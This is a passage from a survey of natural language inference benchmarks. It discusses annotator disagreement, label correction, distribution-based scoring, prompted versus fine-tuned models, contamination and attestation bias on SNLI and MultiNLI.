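One of the shortest disputed pairs comes from Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* The premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". In ChaosNLI, 49 people chose neutral, 26 contradiction and 25 entailment. Each answer fits a reasonable reading:

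- **Neutral.** "Can be" means only that an office is sometimes very helpful. Whether any offices are very unhelpful is a separate question, which the premise leaves open.
- **Contradiction.** The sentence sounds like a recommendation from a guidebook. A writer who recommends the offices is describing them as good in general, and the hypothesis conflicts with that.
- **Entailment.** A writer who thought that all the offices were helpful would have written "are". "Can be" suggests that some are not, though getting from "not very helpful" to "very unhelpful" takes a further step.

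Under the strict definition from formal semantics, the pair is neutral. The PASCAL definition relies on the typical reader and gives a less clear answer, because fewer than half of these readers chose even the most common label. If five new people with the same spread of opinions voted on the pair, the gold label would be neutral 48% of the time, contradiction 11% and entailment 10%. The other 30% of the time, no label would win a majority and the pair would drop out of the test.

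People can also disagree over a label because they understand a word slightly differently. One premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. Of 100 people, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes the split to different ideas of how electronics relates to technology. Another possible reason is that "generally" allows for exceptions.

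Disagreement is hard to predict from the wording alone. Choi used a program to mark words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change the inferences a sentence supports. Hypotheses with such words attracted somewhat more disagreement, though the difference was sensitive to the program's mistakes. Together, these features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across pairs. The program marks no word in the tourist-office sentences as changing the direction of inference.

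*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts annotators' own explanations from two sets of relabelled pairs into eight kinds. In the sample used to check the sorting, the most common kind, at about 40%, was that the premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis. Explanations based on what a speaker implies came next, at under 20%.

### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

A hundred labels per pair can show that people disagree, but not whether the minority misread the sentences. To tell genuine disagreement from error, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) had four annotators with training in computational linguistics label 500 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Each annotator could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a sentence to justify each. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for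 its label, without knowing who had written it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who chose it later rejects their own explanation for it. In one pair, the premise says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5". Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. One chose entailment, and another chose contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. The last two later rejected their own reasoning, so entailment and contradiction both count as errors, even though two other annotators still accepted the argument for contradiction.

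| | Different labels in total | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After annotators checked their own work | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After the other annotators checked it | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The annotators later judged about 15% of their labels to be errors, so some of the apparent disagreement came from mistakes. But the pairs still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average. These figures would be lower for MultiNLI as a whole, because these pairs are disputed ones.

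The method may overcount errors. An annotator who sees three good arguments for neutral may abandon a defensible contradiction label, and the records don't show whether the annotator corrected a slip or had a change of mind. The method may also miss errors that an annotator repeats. Of the rejected neutral explanations, 60 percent were rejected by the other annotators but still accepted by the person who wrote them.

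Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these second-round judgments to ask whether the disagreement comes from the sentences or the people. A single gold label is defensible if the same pairs are hard for everyone, but it hides real differences if people have their own stable ways of reading. The estimated variance in the odds of accepting an explanation was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between sentence pairs, 0.23 between combinations of writer and judge, and 0.02 between writers.

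Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people describe the data better than a single truth does, but the figures are more mixed. Sentence pairs matter almost as much as judges, and the differences between judges may be differences in strictness, since a lenient judge accepts more explanations of every kind. The best sign that people read differently is that some consistently accept each other's reasoning, but this effect is much smaller. With only four annotators, all these estimates are rough.

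### Correcting the labels

One response to disagreement is to keep a single label for each pair and fix the labels that are wrong. The headphones pair is a good candidate for this, since a model is currently marked wrong for giving the answer that 93 people in 100 chose.

Each of the four annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study spent about 26 hours on labels and explanations and 15 hours on checking. Together, they spent roughly 20 minutes on each pair. At that rate, MultiNLI's 20,000 test pairs would take more than 6,500 hours. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether a program could find the errors instead, by having several methods rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is higher when true errors come near the top. A random order gets 14.7%, GPT-4 got 31.3%, and a ranking by how many of the other annotators accepted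 the explanations got 46.5%. Counting how many of the four trained annotators had chosen each label got 40.8%, better than counting the votes of 100 untrained crowd workers (32.5%).

Correcting labels can't settle pairs like the one about tourist offices, where annotators disagree because they apply different standards, not because they are careless. Settling these pairs requires choosing a standard, such as strict logic, and teaching it to the annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski object that this would give up the aim of modelling the inferences people make in ordinary life. It would also make test scores harder to interpret for models trained on the old labels, which would lose accuracy for following the convention they were taught.

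### Scoring models against all the answers

The alternative is to treat the spread of human answers as the correct answer. A classifier already gives a probability for each label, so one can compare its probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal measure the difference by the Jensen–Shannon distance. If **p** is the human distribution, **q** is the model's and **m** is the average of the two, then

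JSD(**p**, **q**) = √(½ KL(**p**, **m**) + ½ KL(**q**, **m**)), where KL(**p**, **m**) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ),

and the sum runs over the three labels. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that have no label in common.

For the parachute pair, the human distribution is 50% entailment and 50% neutral. A model that gives entailment 95% and neutral 5% is at a distance of 0.38 from the human one, while a model that gives 60% and 40% is at 0.07. Both choose entailment, so they get the same credit for accuracy, though only the second represents the split.

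| Average distance from 100 people's answers | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Another 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One third for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MultiNLI pairs, a program that gives every label the same probability matches the human distribution of labels as well as RoBERTa does. This partly reflects the choice of pairs, since equal probabilities are a good guess only where people disagree. On the whole benchmark, where most pairs have a clear majority label, RoBERTa's confident answers would be much closer to the human ones. Still, on the MultiNLI pairs, the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet were all more accurate than the base versions but slightly further from the human distribution.

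The training data contain a single label for nearly every pair, so a model gets no direct information about which pairs people disagree on. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT's uncertainty depended mostly on which dataset it had trained on. It nearly always split its probability between labels on the RTE data and typically gave almost all of it to one label on SNLI, whether or not people agreed on the label.

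*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around this kind of scoring. Teams predicted either the distribution of labels for each item or the answers of individual annotators, and the inference data were the first-round labels from VariErr. The organisers replaced cross-entropy, their previous measure, with the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and observed distributions because cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively.

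Matching the distribution is a better goal than matching five votes for predicting how people will take a sentence, but it is less clearly a measure of understanding. First-round labels and crowd votes both include mistakes, so a model would have to predict, for example, that some people will misread the price of newspaper inserts. The distribution also does not describe any one reader. People who split three to two were each fairly confident, so a model that gives 60% to one label and 40% to another matches the group without reasoning like any of its members.

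A benchmark could also report accuracy on the pairs where people agree, since a wrong answer there is more likely to be a real misunderstanding, and compare distributions only on the rest. But five votes are too few to sort the pairs reliably. If 80% of people would choose the same label for a pair, five of them will be unanimous about a third of the time, and the pair will look as clear as one on which everybody agrees.

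## Language models that are prompted instead of trained on the data

A fine-tuned model trains on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same crowd workers who wrote the test pairs, so it can learn their habits along with any skill at inference. A prompted model receives only an instruction, the two sentences and perhaps a few worked examples. Its score is less likely to come from cues such as "sleeping" usually marking a contradiction, because it hasn't been trained on a large set of labelled hypotheses. This advantage disappears if the benchmark's pairs were in its training text. A prompted model's score also depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question and reads the answer.

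### Turning text into a label

A language model gives a probability to every word or symbol that could come next. One way to get a label is to write out the premise and hypothesis, list entailment, neutral and contradiction as options A, B and C, and compare the probabilities of the three letters. If a model given the soccer pair assigns 30% to A, 25% to B, 5% to C and the rest to other words, its answer counts as entailment by a narrow margin.

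This method always produces a label, but a model that favours one letter whatever the sentences are will seem unable to do inference. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested small models this way on 42,000 inference prompts that contained no examples. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chose the same label for nearly all of them, while Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the instructions reliably.

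In the other method, the model writes its answer and a program extracts the label. This suits models that reason before they answer, but the extraction can introduce errors. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked for a label and an explanation, then counted keywords in the first sentence of the reply. They treated a reply that indicated neither entailment nor contradiction as neutral, so an unclear reply counts as correct on a neutral pair and wrong on any other.

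Wording and examples can change the score by several points or more:

- Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, got 65.6% from GPT-3.5 on MultiNLI's matched development pairs without examples. Yuan and colleagues got 56.7% on 3,000 MultiNLI development pairs, with a different prompt and perhaps a different version of the model.
- McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that three large models were sometimes close to guessing without examples. Four examples with explanations were enough to get usable answers from all three.
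- Zgreabăn and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B on SNLI with the prompt that Madaan and colleagues had used, and got 74% to 76% where the original figure was 70%.
- *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise conclusions when they learn new facts, asked two questions in each turn. Models did better on both when the question about entailment came first.

A difference of a few points between prompted models from separate studies therefore says little about which is better at inference.

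### Six models on five benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, using the same prompts for every model. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and three Mistral models. All six had been trained only to predict text, and each model's answer was the option letter to which it gave the highest probability. The five benchmarks were HANS, the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, the third round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, in which a model reads two observations and picks the more plausible explanation of what happened between them.

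Without examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example in the prompt raised their scores a lot, a fourth or fifth added little, and scores stopped improving at about ten. The best models reached 80% to 90% on the easier benchmarks but stayed below 70% on Adversarial NLI, though even there they scored far above a fine-tuned BERT. Within each family, larger models were more accurate on nearly every benchmark. The exception was αNLI, where the Llama model with 70 billion weights already came close to the family's best score of about 85%.

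That first example probably teaches the model more about the format than about inference. A single pair shows that the answer should be a letter and what kind of sentence to expect, but it gives little information about when one sentence follows from another.

To see when the ability appears, Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. They tested both at regular intervals with four examples in the prompt. The larger model began to improve on Adversarial NLI and αNLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. The released Llama model with 8 billion weights does much better, so small models probably acquire the ability late in training.

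They also measured how steadily the scores rose, using a rank correlation that is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones and 0 if later checkpoints score higher half the time. For the larger model it was 0.77 on MultiNLI and 0.64 on SNLI, so a later checkpoint scored higher than an earlier one in roughly 88% and 82% of comparisons. For the smaller model it was 0.34 and 0.05. A developer could use the benchmarks to follow the progress of a large model, but not to compare closely spaced versions of a small one.

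### Which answers count as wrong

Madaan and colleagues then examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong, and judged that all of them left some room for interpretation. In one, the premise is that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI, the collection of disputed pairs. In another, the premise is that the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's the best. The gold label is neutral, but the model answered entailment, as did 66 of 100 people.

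They concluded that most of the model's mistakes on MultiNLI are cases where people may disagree too. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the published examples come from ChaosNLI, which contains only pairs that the original annotators disagreed on. If the other errors also came from ChaosNLI, some ambiguity was guaranteed.

Their other figures can be used for a rough check. The model matched the gold label on 64.0% of ChaosNLI's 1,599 MultiNLI pairs, so it missed about 575. If its accuracy on the whole development set was between 80% and 90%, it made between 980 and 1,960 errors in all, and the disputed pairs would account for 30% to 60% of them. The other errors were on pairs where at least four of the five original annotators had agreed, though some of those pairs are also debatable.

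The same data show whose answers the models match. The first row below gives fine-tuned RoBERTa's scores, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured when they built ChaosNLI. The other rows come from Madaan and colleagues.

| Model | MultiNLI pairs, gold label | MultiNLI pairs, majority of 100 | SNLI pairs, gold label | SNLI pairs, majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large), fine-tuned | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
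| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |

On the disputed MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa beats every prompted model when they are scored against the gold labels. When they are scored against the majority label from 100 people, the three largest prompted models beat RoBERTa by 3.5 to 6 points. Some of RoBERTa's lead on the gold labels therefore came from learning how MultiNLI's own annotators voted. On SNLI, RoBERTa stays more than ten points ahead with either set of labels.

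Madaan and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for the three labels with the spread of the 100 human answers. The models were closer to the human answers than BERT or a program that gives every label the same probability, but still much further away than a second group of people. Larger models came closer, and the distance shrank steadily during training. Nie, Zhou and Bansal had found no such benefit from size among fine-tuned models. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on single labels teaches a model to be confident, while ordinary text contains the full range of ways people use a sentence.

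### Why small fine-tuned models can win

Aluguvelly compared fine-tuned models with models prompted without examples on the same development pairs. The last two columns give scores after a program made the pairs informal by swapping in slang, replacing nouns and verbs with emoji, and adding a filler such as "no cap" to the hypothesis.

| Model | Training on the benchmark | SNLI | MultiNLI | SNLI, informal | MultiNLI, informal |
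|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (355 million weights) | yes | 93.1% | 90.6% | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| ELECTRA-small (14 million weights) | yes | 89.1% | 81.5% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 87.9% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 66.7% | 65.6% | 61.5% | 64.6% |

ELECTRA-small, a tiny network by current standards, beats GPT-4o-mini on SNLI. Prompted models may be worse at inference, or they may be as good or better but haven't learned the benchmark's conventions, such as that two captions always describe the same photo.

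The results on the informal pairs favour the second explanation. Adding a filler word to the hypothesis lowered ELECTRA-small's score on SNLI by 8.9 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 1.6. ELECTRA-small often answered "contradiction" when a pair ended in an unfamiliar word like "deadass", although such words add no claim. Its skill evidently depended on the kind of sentence it was trained on. The emoji results are less informative because ELECTRA's vocabulary has no emoji, so the network receives a blank marker in place of each one.

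Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide stronger evidence. The eight models they prompted correctly labelled nearly all of the new pairs in MultiNLI's style but did much worse on MultiNLI itself. Weak inference would have lowered both scores, so it does not explain the gap.

The errors also tend to involve the neutral label, which depends most on convention because it requires a decision about how much a reader may assume. De Paiva and colleagues tested ten models on 279 pairs about category theory, a branch of mathematics. Most of the models recognised over 80% of the entailments and over 90% of the contradictions, but only 48% to 85% of the neutral pairs. Llama 3 labelled 35% of the neutral pairs as contradictions.

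Even so, some of the mistakes were failures of inference. In one example, the premise is that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group (a set with an operation whose order doesn't matter), and the hypothesis is that monopoles in general do. None of the first five models gave the right answer, neutral. Other models treated a statement about a special case as unconditional, and answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis denied the general claim. In about a tenth of the cases where the models answered "contradiction", they changed their answer when the two sentences were swapped. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may avoid such errors.

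Prompted models can trail fine-tuned ones even on tasks that don't involve inference. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared the two on labelling the emotion in a text. Under nearly every way of averaging the test sets, three leading prompted systems scored between 0 and 2.6 points below classifiers fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Emotion labels also depend on how a particular group of annotators separates the categories, which a fine-tuned model can learn but a prompted model has to guess.

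On MultiNLI, unfamiliar conventions probably explain most of the gap for strong models. This explanation is weaker for SNLI, where RoBERTa kept its lead on the disputed pairs even when scored against the majority label from 100 people. A direct test would be to put SNLI's original instructions in the prompt, including the rule about the shared photo, and check whether the models make fewer errors on neutral pairs and contradictions.

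### Has ordinary inference become too easy?

De Paiva and colleagues remark that models are not saturated on mathematical inference, in contrast to inference in ordinary language, but their results give little support for this contrast. They tested no ordinary-language pairs, and Claude 3 scored 91.0% on their mathematical pairs, higher than any of the eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on MultiNLI. Madaan and colleagues, to whom De Paiva and colleagues were responding, had also found that not all ordinary-language benchmarks were saturated.

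The answer depends on the meaning of "saturated". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that any model reaches. Their index compares the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*], and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

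Here *n* is the number of test items, and *S* is close to 1 for a saturated benchmark. The standard error formula would divide by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* so that very large test sets don't automatically look unsaturated.

The five best MultiNLI scores from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis range from 89.3% to 80.7%. If each score covers all 9,815 pairs, *R* is about 1.7 and *S* is about 0.05, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low saturation. The five best fine-tuned models on SNLI score between about 92% and 94.7%, and their *S* is about 0.55, or moderate saturation. MultiNLI therefore still separates prompted models, but the differences may reflect how closely each model follows the annotators' conventions, since the same models rank very differently on Adversarial NLI.

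### Test pairs in the training text

Prompting loses its main advantage if the model has already trained on the benchmark, a problem called contamination. SNLI's test labels and MultiNLI's development labels are public, so a language model may have trained on them as part of its web data. Some developers also deliberately include inference pairs when they train a model to follow instructions. Google's FLAN collection, for example, contains training pairs from both SNLI and MultiNLI. A model trained on those pairs may get no further training before the test, but it has already learned from the benchmarks' own examples.

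Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of their own two models for eight-token sequences from the test items. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped with the training text, but accuracy on the items with little overlap was virtually the same as accuracy on all items. The overlap probably comes from the premises, which are copied from public sources, and a premise alone doesn't reveal the label.

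The result is reassuring about the larger model. It is weak evidence about the smaller one, which scored at chance on both benchmarks and so had no inflated score to detect. It also doesn't extend to models that other companies trained on other text.

The signs of contamination are more worrying for XNLI, whose items were written in the MultiNLI style and translated into other languages. Earlier studies flagged seven of ten models as contaminated with it, according to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026). Those studies looked for overlapping text and used statistical tests of whether an item was in a model's training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues did not retest XNLI, but their results for other data sets show how much such methods can disagree.

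| Data set | Models flagged by earlier studies | Model–language combinations flagged by the new test |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 9 of 10 | 67.9% |
| FLORES (translation) | 7 of 7 | 1.2% |
| XNLI (inference) | 7 of 10 | not tested |

The new test checks whether a model benefits from memorising an item's exact wording by comparing how it handles the original with how it handles nine paraphrases. XNLI could resemble either of the other rows. Its age is a reason to suspect contamination, because the older data sets in the survey showed much more contamination than recent ones. Models trained on the English version of a test also got inflated scores on its translations.

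Model developers rarely publish contamination analyses, which were missing from 87% of the 23 releases from 2024 to 2026 that Uppadhyay and colleagues checked. The best evidence that memorisation is not the main source of high scores is still Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's set of new pairs, which were too recent for the models to have trained on. If the models had memorised much of MultiNLI, they should have scored higher on it than on the new pairs, but they scored lower. Contamination could still have raised their MultiNLI scores by a few points without reversing that order.

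### Judging the hypothesis by whether it is familiar

Even a language model that has not been trained on any of the test pairs has learned many facts from its training text, and it may label a hypothesis as entailed because the hypothesis is true, whatever the premise says. McKenna and colleagues call this the attestation bias. In one of their test pairs, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand". A model that recognises the second sentence as a known fact will get this right without using the first.

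To separate the two, they first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had called the hypothesis true as when they had not. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, too few to explain a doubling unless they were concentrated among the hypotheses the models had called true.

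McKenna and colleagues also swapped the names in a pair for others of the same type, for example replacing India's rice exports with oatmeal cookie exports from Sloterdijk, a rarely mentioned place. The models' answers changed even though such a swap doesn't affect the inference, which suggests that the models had been using the names to retrieve memorized facts.

A second bias concerns word frequency. Specific expressions are usually rarer than general ones, so when the premise uses a rare expression and the hypothesis a common one, the premise often entails the hypothesis. For example, "consists chiefly of alcohol" is rarer than "contains alcohol" and entails it. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise had the rarer expression. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) follows up on this result with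 models fine-tuned on datasets including MultiNLI.

Attestation bias resembles the behavior of a hypothesis-only classifier, which also answers without the premise, but *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias comes from pretraining, while the classifier learns from flaws in a particular data set. Gururangan and colleagues' lists of suspicious words would therefore not detect attestation bias.

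McKenna and colleagues didn't test SNLI or MultiNLI, and the bias probably affects the two differently. SNLI's hypotheses are about anonymous people in photographs, so a model's training text contains no information about whether "the man" is sleeping. MultiNLI's government reports and magazine articles name real people and events. For example, if the premise is only that the 9/11 commission held hearings, and the hypothesis is that it published its report in 2004, the gold label should be neutral, but a model that relies on familiarity would answer "entailment".

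Later work suggests that the problem has not disappeared, though it is less severe in some tests:

- De Paiva and colleagues replaced every premise in their mathematical pairs with the unrelated theorem "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four models answered "neutral" for 96% to 100% of the pairs, as they should. Many of these hypotheses describe what a particular paper does, however, so a model had few familiar facts to fall back on.
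- *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) asked models to assume a changed fact and combine it with others they had learned. Leading models had trouble with this, and simple fine-tuning wasn't always enough to fix it.
- *DERELAB* found a related bias, in which models hold on to a conclusion after new facts have weakened it, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion and still answered that the conclusion followed. Extended reasoning before the answer suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

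*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a theory of such errors. It measures a model's error on a prompt as the distance between the probabilities the model gives to possible answers and those a correct reading would give. Frequent patterns in the training text pull the model towards a common answer even when the prompt calls for a different one. On this account, the errors should be worst for pairs whose premise contradicts common knowledge. SNLI and MultiNLI contain few such pairs because most of their premises are ordinary true statements or plausible fiction. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would follow a premise that contradicts common knowledge.

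### Who still uses the benchmarks

Developers of large language models have largely stopped reporting these scores. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the major releases up to 2024, only GPT-3's included an inference benchmark, one part of Adversarial NLI. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025. Their final list of 60 benchmarks includes Adversarial NLI and GLUE, which has MultiNLI as one of its tasks, but does not list SNLI or MultiNLI separately. Their absence may partly reflect the selection rules, which required an up-to-date leaderboard. Scores for 2026 models come mainly from academic tests such as the one by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis.

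Researchers in 2026 use the two data sets mostly to study particular weaknesses and to train small models. Aluguvelly used them to find out why informal text causes errors. Feng and Bikakis used them to build a system whose reasoning people can inspect. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) tested four small models, all trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, on judging SNLI sentences one fact at a time. Their accuracy was 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than when they judged whole sentences. The gap is small, but a model that applied the labels consistently would do no better on whole sentences.
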